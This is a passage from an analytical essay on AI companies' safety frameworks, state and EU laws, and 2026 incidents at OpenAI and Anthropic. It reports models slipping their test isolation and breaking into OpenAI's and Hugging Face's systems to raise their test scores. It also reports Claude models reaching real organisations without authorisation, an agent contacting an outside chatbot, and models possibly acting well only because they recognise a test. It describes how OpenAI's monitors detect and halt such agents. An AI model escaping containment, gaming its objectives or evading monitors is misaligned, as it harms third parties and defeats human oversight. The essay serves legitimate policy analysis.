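An action is good evidence of sincerity only if a company that merely wanted to look safe would be unlikely to take it. By this test, some items on Amodei's list are much stronger evidence than others. The biology filters block paying customers, and refusing Chinese companies loses sales. Reports cost less and improve the company's image. Export controls may hurt Anthropic's foreign rivals more than they hurt Anthropic. Mowshowitz doesn't think any of these actions was a scheme, but he believes other considerations forced the company to act in several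 cases.

Together, these actions make it hard to believe that Anthropic's leaders care only about appearances. They are much weaker evidence that the company will keep any particular promise, because the same leaders dropped the promise to pause. Amodei explained the items on Calvin's list largely by his theory of a "race to the top". Someone can sincerely hold this theory and use it to justify almost anything that keeps the company ahead. Establishing that Anthropic's leaders mean well therefore does little to help outsiders predict what the company will do next.

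Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon was resigning from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI. Coxon said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. This is one researcher's judgement, though it is informed by work at both companies.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuses it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The share sale raised more than $81 billion.

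Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the Center for AI Safety's three charges behind the statement. The Center argued that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as one of the company's main advantages. It also cited Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Guillaume Verdon also signed, although he founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The coalition is unusually broad, but readers can learn little from it about what should replace the frameworks, because someone who wants to halt AI and someone who wants no limits can both dislike Anthropic's marketing. A few of those involved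 have ties to Anthropic's competitors. Igor Babuschkin cofounded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI.

Some of the charges are better supported than others. Anthropic openly warns about self-improving AI and openly tries to stay at the frontier, so the dispute is about whether its reasons for doing both are good enough. It did weaken its policy, but the statement's claim that it did so "quietly" is unfair, since the company announced version 3.0 and explained the change. The word fits some of the smaller revisions better. The statement also doesn't show that Anthropic is worse than its rivals, whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored lower. But as Mowshowitz points out, a company can be the most careful in its industry and still not be safe, and this is the most reasonable reading of the statement.

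Other companies have weakened their pledges too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July report that found companies working with militaries after they had once broadly prohibited such work. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI risk, named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among them.

### What the laws require of a framework

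The hope that voluntary policies would become regulation has partly come true in California, New York and the European Union.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Companies could sign from mid-2025; enforcement of the underlying AI Act duties from August 2026 |
| What the company must do | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours | Give regulators a framework and a report on each model; define measurable levels of risk |
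| What the company decides | Its thresholds, and which safeguards are enough | The same | Where the levels of risk lie, and which are acceptable |
| When it must hold back a model | Only if its own framework requires this | The same | When the risk is unacceptable by the criteria it has set |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for each violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Fines under the AI Act of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

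SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects model weights and manages the risk from models it uses only internally. The company can change the framework at any time, provided it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days of a significant change.

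SB 53 addresses safety-washing directly by prohibiting developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. A company therefore risks legal action if it publishes a promise and secretly ignores it, but not if it openly drops the promise.

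Calvin's complaint about a second framework matters here because SB 53 binds a company to the framework it publishes to comply with the law, which for Anthropic and OpenAI is separate from the voluntary one. Anthropic says it wants its scaling policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, rather than "address every obligation we face". That is a sensible reason, but it lets the more ambitious document stay voluntary while the enforceable one contains little more than the law demands. This partly defeats the hope that the law would make the ambitious promises binding.

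The EU's code is the most demanding of the three. It covers cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses still has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission can restrict a model or order a company to withdraw it from the European market, which would hurt most developers far more than a Californian fine.

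### A complaint about OpenAI

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first prominent allegation of a breach under the law. It accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had treated the model as being at the High level for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project said the company had not put in place the safeguards against misalignment that go with that level.

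OpenAI denied any breach. It argued that these safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber abilities could also act on its own over long periods, and said it had no strong evidence that this one could. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that the company should at least have amended the text before the release.

Only California's Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53, so the complaint has no legal force of its own and doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the law. It does illustrate a weakness in the law. Companies write their own rules, so vague wording gives them some protection because they can later argue that the rules were unclear. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company of OpenAI's size. But before SB 53, only OpenAI's reputation would have been at stake. Companies now have a legal reason to check the wording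 of their rules before they release a model.

### Did frameworks displace stronger laws?

The best evidence for displacement comes from New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act much closer to SB 53. SB 53, which was built on company frameworks, thus became the template for weakening a stronger bill, much as Campos had feared.

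But frameworks may not have caused the change. Technology companies were lobbying hard against the bill, and the federal government was hostile to state AI laws. Hochul might have weakened the bill under this pressure even without a Californian model to copy.

California's history is similar. In 2024, the legislature passed SB 1047, which would also have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic asked lawmakers to narrow the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, and they made some of the changes. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, while OpenAI opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it targeted models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, not that voluntary frameworks already existed.

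This record partly supports critics of Anthropic's lobbying. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, accuses the company's leaders of working to kill and water down regulation. "Kill" is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's eventual position on SB 1047 or its support for SB 53, but "water down" fairly describes what the company asked for in 2024.

Other people accuse Anthropic of wanting too much regulation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that rules designed for a company of Anthropic's size are barriers to entry for a start-up with ten employees. In Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025), Amodei answers that California's SB 53 exempts small firms. The exemption largely meets the objection to SB 53, but not to every law Anthropic might support.

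### Anthropic's draft federal bill

The more serious test of Anthropic's intentions came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published details of a confidential bill the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have to report it within 72 hours.

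The government could then block a model, but only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

Anthropic took these figures from California's SB 53, where they help define the risks that a company must write about, so a fairly high figure mainly limits paperwork. In the draft, they would limit when the government could act, and the requirement that a risk be imminent makes that limit much stricter. Suppose a model creates a 2 percent chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people at some point in the next year. The expected toll is 2,000 deaths, far above 50, but an attacker might need months to prepare, so the company could argue that the danger was not imminent.

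The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill already under discussion. He argued that it might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger laws later. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would replace.

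Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the company's draft bill as a starting point for discussion, in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the government needed a way to stop a model quickly, but that courts should guard against abuse of such a large power. He compared this to how governments handle urgent dangers in workplaces. Mowshowitz objected that a workplace accident doesn't threaten permanent loss of control over the future, and that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He added that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be the evaluators the company would choose.

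Cimino accepted some of the criticism and said Anthropic would reconsider the damage figures and make it clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, also reported the planned revision. Amodei later said that he had not read the text and that his staff had gone beyond their task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account makes a deliberate plan by him less likely, but it is not very reassuring about how the company manages its lobbying.

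The draft is mixed evidence that frameworks displace regulation. It would have added outside evaluators and a formal power to block a model, neither of which SB 53 provides. But it would have removed state powers in exchange, at a time when politicians seemed willing to consider tougher rules. Because it never became law, it shows what Anthropic was prepared to accept, not what the public has already lost because of frameworks.

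### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far preferred a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). Reuters (2026), in *Trump’s AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

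The accord's outside audits would go further than SB 53, which requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors but doesn't require an audit. Common minimum standards would also be new, since companies have set their own. But the commitments are voluntary, so a company that withdraws would face political pressure rather than a fine. The accord is too recent for anyone to know whether it will become a first draft of a law, as company frameworks did in California, or give Congress a reason not to pass one.

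### Does any law require a pause?

Karnofsky had hoped that frameworks would lead to laws requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain circumstances. In February 2026 he conceded that governments had not come close to requiring either. A commenter on his post replied that the EU's code already does this, because it lets a company proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable.

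The commenter was partly right. A signatory that finds a risk unacceptable must reduce it before going ahead, a requirement that resembles the promise Anthropic dropped from its scaling policy that month. But each company proposes its own criteria for unacceptable risk, and the code doesn't prescribe specific defences against state-backed thieves or specific tests for deception. How strict the code is in practice will depend on whether the Commission challenges criteria that are too lenient.

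In the United States, Karnofsky's concession still holds. SB 53 and the RAISE Act enforce whatever a company has written, the accord is voluntary, and Anthropic's bill was only a draft. The government can intervene without a specific law. Mowshowitz writes that it has already blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in practice, but in "a terrible ad hoc fashion" that damaged relations with allies. Such intervention may stop a dangerous model, but companies cannot prepare for it as they can for a published rule.

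Karnofsky thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than to require something new. If he is right, frameworks help to produce laws but also limit what those laws require, and a company that weakens its commitments makes a strong law less likely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he accepts that regulators might see the revised policy as a sign that companies' earlier promises had meant little, or might conclude that companies cannot keep the risk low without regulation.

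## What companies did when models reached the thresholds

Where no law requires a pause, a framework restrains a company only if its leaders follow it when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic faced a fairly easy test in 2025 when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, because it could add them while continuing its other work. OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026, when it found that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, its framework could require it to halt development.

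### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had already slowed down by then because of a different model. In July, it was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to reveal their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models got round the controls meant to isolate them, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had rated High for cyberattacks.

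OpenAI was not monitoring that model. It had concentrated its monitoring on the models its staff used at work and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest. Constantin reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards it was using for customers at the time would have prevented the breach. So it probably had good enough protections but wasn't using them in its own laboratory.

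The framework required little in this situation, because its High-level safeguards against misalignment apply only once a model is in large-scale internal use. Its testing rules mainly cover models that OpenAI plans to release and internal agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones. If OpenAI's own forecasts suggest that a model still in development could pose a severe risk, OpenAI chooses when to apply the framework. A company that underestimates a model is therefore likely not to apply the framework to it.

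After the breach, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the other work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

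In August, OpenAI presented this pause as part of its response to both the breach and Astra's abilities. But by 30 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the breach forced the pause in training, and OpenAI's September account also links the two weeks to the breach. OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be Critical until 6 August, so that finding cannot explain why the pause began.

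### From a possible to a confirmed crossing

OpenAI announced its finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), writing that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in Astra. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

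OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, which included isolated testing environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Work that met the rules continued, and OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment research into the new environments. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

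The framework's wording is stricter than that. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and some development of Astra continued. OpenAI's best defence is that it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical. When OpenAI only forecasts that a model will become Critical, the framework requires additional safeguards during development, which OpenAI was adding.

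OpenAI complied on that reading, but there is a loophole because the framework sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is Critical. A company can build the safeguards while the question is open and never have to halt. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the decision for this reason, and it needed time to run more tests. A rule that treated "cannot rule out" as crossing the threshold would have removed the doubt.

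On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also on hold, along with a significant number of Astra projects. It described a new monitoring system in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. If they find something suspicious, more powerful automated systems examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a breach of a critical security boundary seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

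Monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. That is a substantial increase, but it applies only to those models, not to all of OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI required the system for all reinforcement learning, and all tests with tools, on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In effect, OpenAI created a new threshold well below Critical, but it did this in an announcement rather than in the framework.

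By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to call Astra Critical. The model had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while doing so it found and used two unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the underlying computer.

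In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. The public therefore never saw OpenAI in the situation it had written the halt rule for, where it had declared a model Critical but had no safeguards it considered adequate. OpenAI had also restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before the announcement.

### How strong were the safeguards?

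OpenAI did not publish its promised update to the framework before Astra became Critical. Instead, it said in the September announcement that the safeguards had to stop malicious users from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws or attack well-protected targets, and had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including filters and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, so the refusal rate alone can't show whether the protection was sufficient. Under its framework, OpenAI sets a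 required level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but the announcement didn't give the level Astra had to reach.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. It gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards customers get, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. That is encouraging, though Collman and colleagues would point out that a capable model may recognise such a test and behave well for that reason.

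*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported on the day of the announcement that OpenAI planned to offer advanced cybersecurity work first to a small group of testers, then to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI warned other customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. Its 2025 framework had listed restricting access to trusted users as one of its methods, so OpenAI followed this part of the framework much as written. It has since released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

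### Another halt in September

OpenAI soon had to stop again after an agent in a training exercise found a gap in the environment's isolation on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began to investigate three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers.

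The monitoring worked well compared with July. But the isolation failed only three weeks after OpenAI called its safeguards sufficient, and staff took much longer to stop the work than the 30-minute limit OpenAI had described in August. That limit may not have applied, since it covered only the highest-priority alerts. OpenAI later introduced a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

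The framework required only a review of the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders stopped work on all of the company's most capable models. This halt was broader than the one they had imposed when they found that Astra might be Critical.

### Did OpenAI act too late?

Critics who say OpenAI paused too late have a strong case on the July breach. The company improved its isolation and monitoring only after a model had broken into another company's systems, although its 2025 framework had warned of this danger. OpenAI responded much faster to Astra, announcing the finding within a day and restricting the model before anyone had reported harm from it.

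Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns to be "predictable, verifiable" and to apply to all leading companies, rather than depend on "ad hoc decisions". He also thought companies still lacked serious controls to prevent such incidents. His objection to ad hoc decisions would apply even if OpenAI had timed every pause well, because outsiders could not have known in advance when the company would stop or for how long.

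OpenAI was also reorganising the staff who assess these risks. In August, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the breach. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report, then added the denial and acknowledged that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

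Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle risks such as biology and cybersecurity, but they dispute whether this still amounts to a preparedness team. OpenAI says these leaders all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The change did not obviously break the framework, which gives the main duties to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership and does not require a dedicated team. A critic could reasonably worry that nobody below Jain sees all the risks together, but the available reports don't show that the change affected any decision about Astra.

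### The unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" its framework to cover safeguards throughout training as well as release, and said it intended to involve outside organisations. On 28 September, it reported in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to turn its new practices into rules. For 7 October to 9 November, OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a new version of the document that describes how its models should behave, among other safety publications, but no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains its safeguards at each stage from training to release.

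These documents suggest that the new framework may depend less on capability thresholds. In September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced reinforcement learning run. This would apply whether or not a model had crossed a threshold. Under the November document, a model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞 adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence of safety is insufficient.

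This approach would address a complaint about the old approach, because a company that underestimated a model would still have to document its safeguards. But OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and expects its guidelines to change. Until it publishes the new framework, nobody can tell which of these practices will become commitments. The April 2025 text also covers a narrower range of situations than OpenAI now says it needs to control.

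### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also held back models in 2026, and did not give the general public access to its Mythos-class models until June. Its framework did not require this delay, which the company's leaders chose separately. The framework has no cyber threshold, and Anthropic had not declared that any of these models had crossed its AI research threshold or its higher biological threshold.

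OpenAI had a cyber threshold and used it to explain why it was slowing down Astra, while Anthropic restricted a model with strong cyber abilities without having such a threshold. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that Astra might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. That may be true of development, but Anthropic had already delayed general access to its model.

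In August, Anthropic wrote in a report that it did not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* contrasted this position with OpenAI's slowdown. Anthropic had also disclosed security incidents in July, in which three Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations during badly configured tests. Meta reported a similar incident in early August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Three companies had lost control of models during tests within a few weeks, but their frameworks did not lead them to a common response.

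Anthropic's conclusion was consistent with its own rules, since the company did not think it had crossed the AI research threshold by mid-July. But the conclusion depended on staff following the safeguards. A safeguard gives less protection than it appears to on paper if staff may fail to apply it, as the case of OpenAI's unmonitored model had just shown.

By the end of November, Anthropic's leaders had decided to slow down after all. They postponed the main training run for the company's next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. They also decided to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. The announcement came about three weeks after Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold, which raises the question of whether its framework required the delay.

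Crossing the threshold probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay, because its promises to delay also depend on its rivals' position. Amodei called the steps "voluntary and unilateral" and presented them as demonstrating principles he wants governments to make law. The crossing may well have influenced his thinking, since he was worried about how fast AI was improving itself. But an outsider who knew only the framework could not have predicted a six-week delay.

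Amodei also made a much larger promise in passing. He believes that people can build AI safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of an if-then commitment, but the condition is a belief held by Anthropic's leaders, with no test for when they should hold it.

### Six weeks or three days?

Delaying one training run may do little to delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay using a model built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The median result was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, about a twentieth of its length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

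The figure is so small because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their training methods while they wait, so a run that starts in January should use its computing power better than one that started in November, and the company can recover much of the lost time.

The 14-day waiting period could matter more, because it slows the use of AI to build better AI. Lifland estimates that if the rule stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic has adopted its 14-day period only as an experiment.

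The forecast estimates how much later dangerous models would arrive, but Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its safeguards before training. Six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if the next model is equally dangerous and arrives almost as soon, depending on what Anthropic finishes in that time. A company that achieved little in those weeks would have delayed training for almost no benefit.

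Lifland welcomes the delay but objects to relying on thresholds at all. He and his colleagues doubt that governments should control the pace of AI development by blocking models that reach certain capabilities without better safety measures. They would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. They think it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so they want companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown.

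### Would the companies have slowed down anyway?

The table compares the main decisions with what each company's framework required.

| Decision | What the framework required |
|---|---|
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after the July breach | No such pause |
| OpenAI restricted work on Astra from 7 August | Additional safeguards during development, and a halt if the model was Critical and OpenAI had not specified adequate ones |
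| OpenAI limited access to Astra's cyber abilities | Adequate safeguards, which OpenAI could choose |
| OpenAI halted its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | A review of the safeguards |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos-class models from the public until June | No such delay |
| Anthropic continued without a pause in August | No pause |
| Anthropic postponed a training run in November | A delay only under conditions about its rivals |

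Only the decisions about Astra followed fairly directly from a framework, and they are good evidence for defenders of these policies. OpenAI named the threshold in advance, reported that a model might have reached it, and accepted higher costs and delays to work it considered important. Despite intense competition, it did not rewrite the threshold first or use its escape clause in the announcements about Astra. This is evidence against the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim, that companies abandon expensive precautions as soon as they have to pay for them.

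But the breach makes it hard to tell from OpenAI's announcements how much the framework contributed. By the time OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it had already paused some training and begun to rebuild its research systems. Altman, usually an advocate of fast progress, had said that the breach affected him "viscerally". OpenAI might have restricted Astra even if it had never published a threshold. The framework may have made the response quicker or more public, or given staff an argument for a longer delay.

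The July breach best supports the critics who dispute the thresholds. The model involved had probably not reached the Critical level, yet it broke into another company's systems. Either the threshold for safeguards during development was too high or the rules left out too many internal tests. OpenAI could fix both problems by adding to its framework the requirements it now applies to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also easily close the loophole in the halt rule.

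Critics of the whole approach put more weight on the fact that leaders made most of these decisions without a rule requiring them. The decisions were often more cautious than the frameworks, which shows that voluntary restraint is possible but not that the frameworks produce it. The same freedom could let leaders do less next time, and a company with different leaders or less money might not have stopped at all.

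The cases also come from companies' own announcements. This favours the frameworks in one respect, because a case may go uncounted if a company misses a dangerous ability or keeps a crossing secret. Declaring a crossing can hurt a company, but it can also help, because a model that is too dangerous to release without special protections sounds impressive to customers and investors, though that does not make the safeguards less real.

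Two companies' actions over a few months are too little evidence to establish a pattern, especially when both were responding to the same run of security incidents. The delays were also short. OpenAI called Astra's safeguards adequate 25 days after first reporting that the model might be Critical. Yudkowsky and others expect companies to keep going when safety would require them to stop for months or years while their rivals continue, and neither company has yet faced that choice.

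## Whether outsiders can check compliance

Outsiders know about most of these decisions only because the companies announced them. The same company usually chose the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and decided how much to publish. When it reports that a model is below a threshold, outsiders cannot tell from that statement whether the judgement was sound or merely convenient.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If a candid company reports "below the threshold" for 90 percent of models that are below it and, by mistake, for 20 percent of those above it, its report should lower the outsider's estimate to about 18 percent. If a company under pressure to keep going gives the same report for 95 percent of models below the threshold and 80 percent of those above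 it, its report should lower the estimate only to about 46 percent. Outsiders have little way of knowing how much the kind of pressure Karnofsky described affects any particular report.

### Checks inside the companies

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, staff experts draft each Risk Report and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will do with its models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after that decision.

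The officer's duties can conflict, because the same person approves decisions about models, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives complaints that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff complain anonymously and choose another recipient, such as an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, staff must be able to send it to a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all complaints, including those the company could not substantiate. Anthropic promises to protect staff who complain, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

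An outside reviewer checks roughly once a year whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but does not check whether its conclusions were correct. The reviewer could confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report on time even if those people had badly underestimated the risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also an internal check, but the leaders it advises appoint its members and can overrule it. In both companies, ordinary employees may be the best check, because they see unreleased models and unedited results. But they depend on the company for their jobs, so they will notice what happens to colleagues who talk to outsiders.

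### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not describe the violations.

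Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him more detail. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

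Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator something it needs, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was justified.

The dismissals could weaken outside oversight even if OpenAI was right. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had discouraged open disagreement on safety, and they urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let in third-party monitors. Evaluators learn a lot from interviews, and an employee who is unsure what the rules allow will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce this problem by writing down what staff may tell an evaluator and showing the evaluator those instructions.

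### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

A full outside review is required only when a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model past the AI research threshold. A report counts as heavily redacted if the public version leaves out information that a reasonable outside researcher would need to judge the overall risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that a report is heavily redacted.

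If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it avoids the compulsory review that might have corrected the mistake. The trust's power to request a review partly solves this problem.

The rules for a compulsory review are fairly strong. Reviewers must understand how tests can mislead and have reasons to be candid, so their income and reputation should not depend entirely on working with Anthropic and similar companies. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers, and anyone above them in their organisation, may not be relatives, partners or housemates of Anthropic's staff. Reviewers see almost everything in the report and publish their comments, including any complaints about how Anthropic treated them, as long as the comments do not reveal confidential information. They also say whether they agree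 with Anthropic's reasons for redactions.

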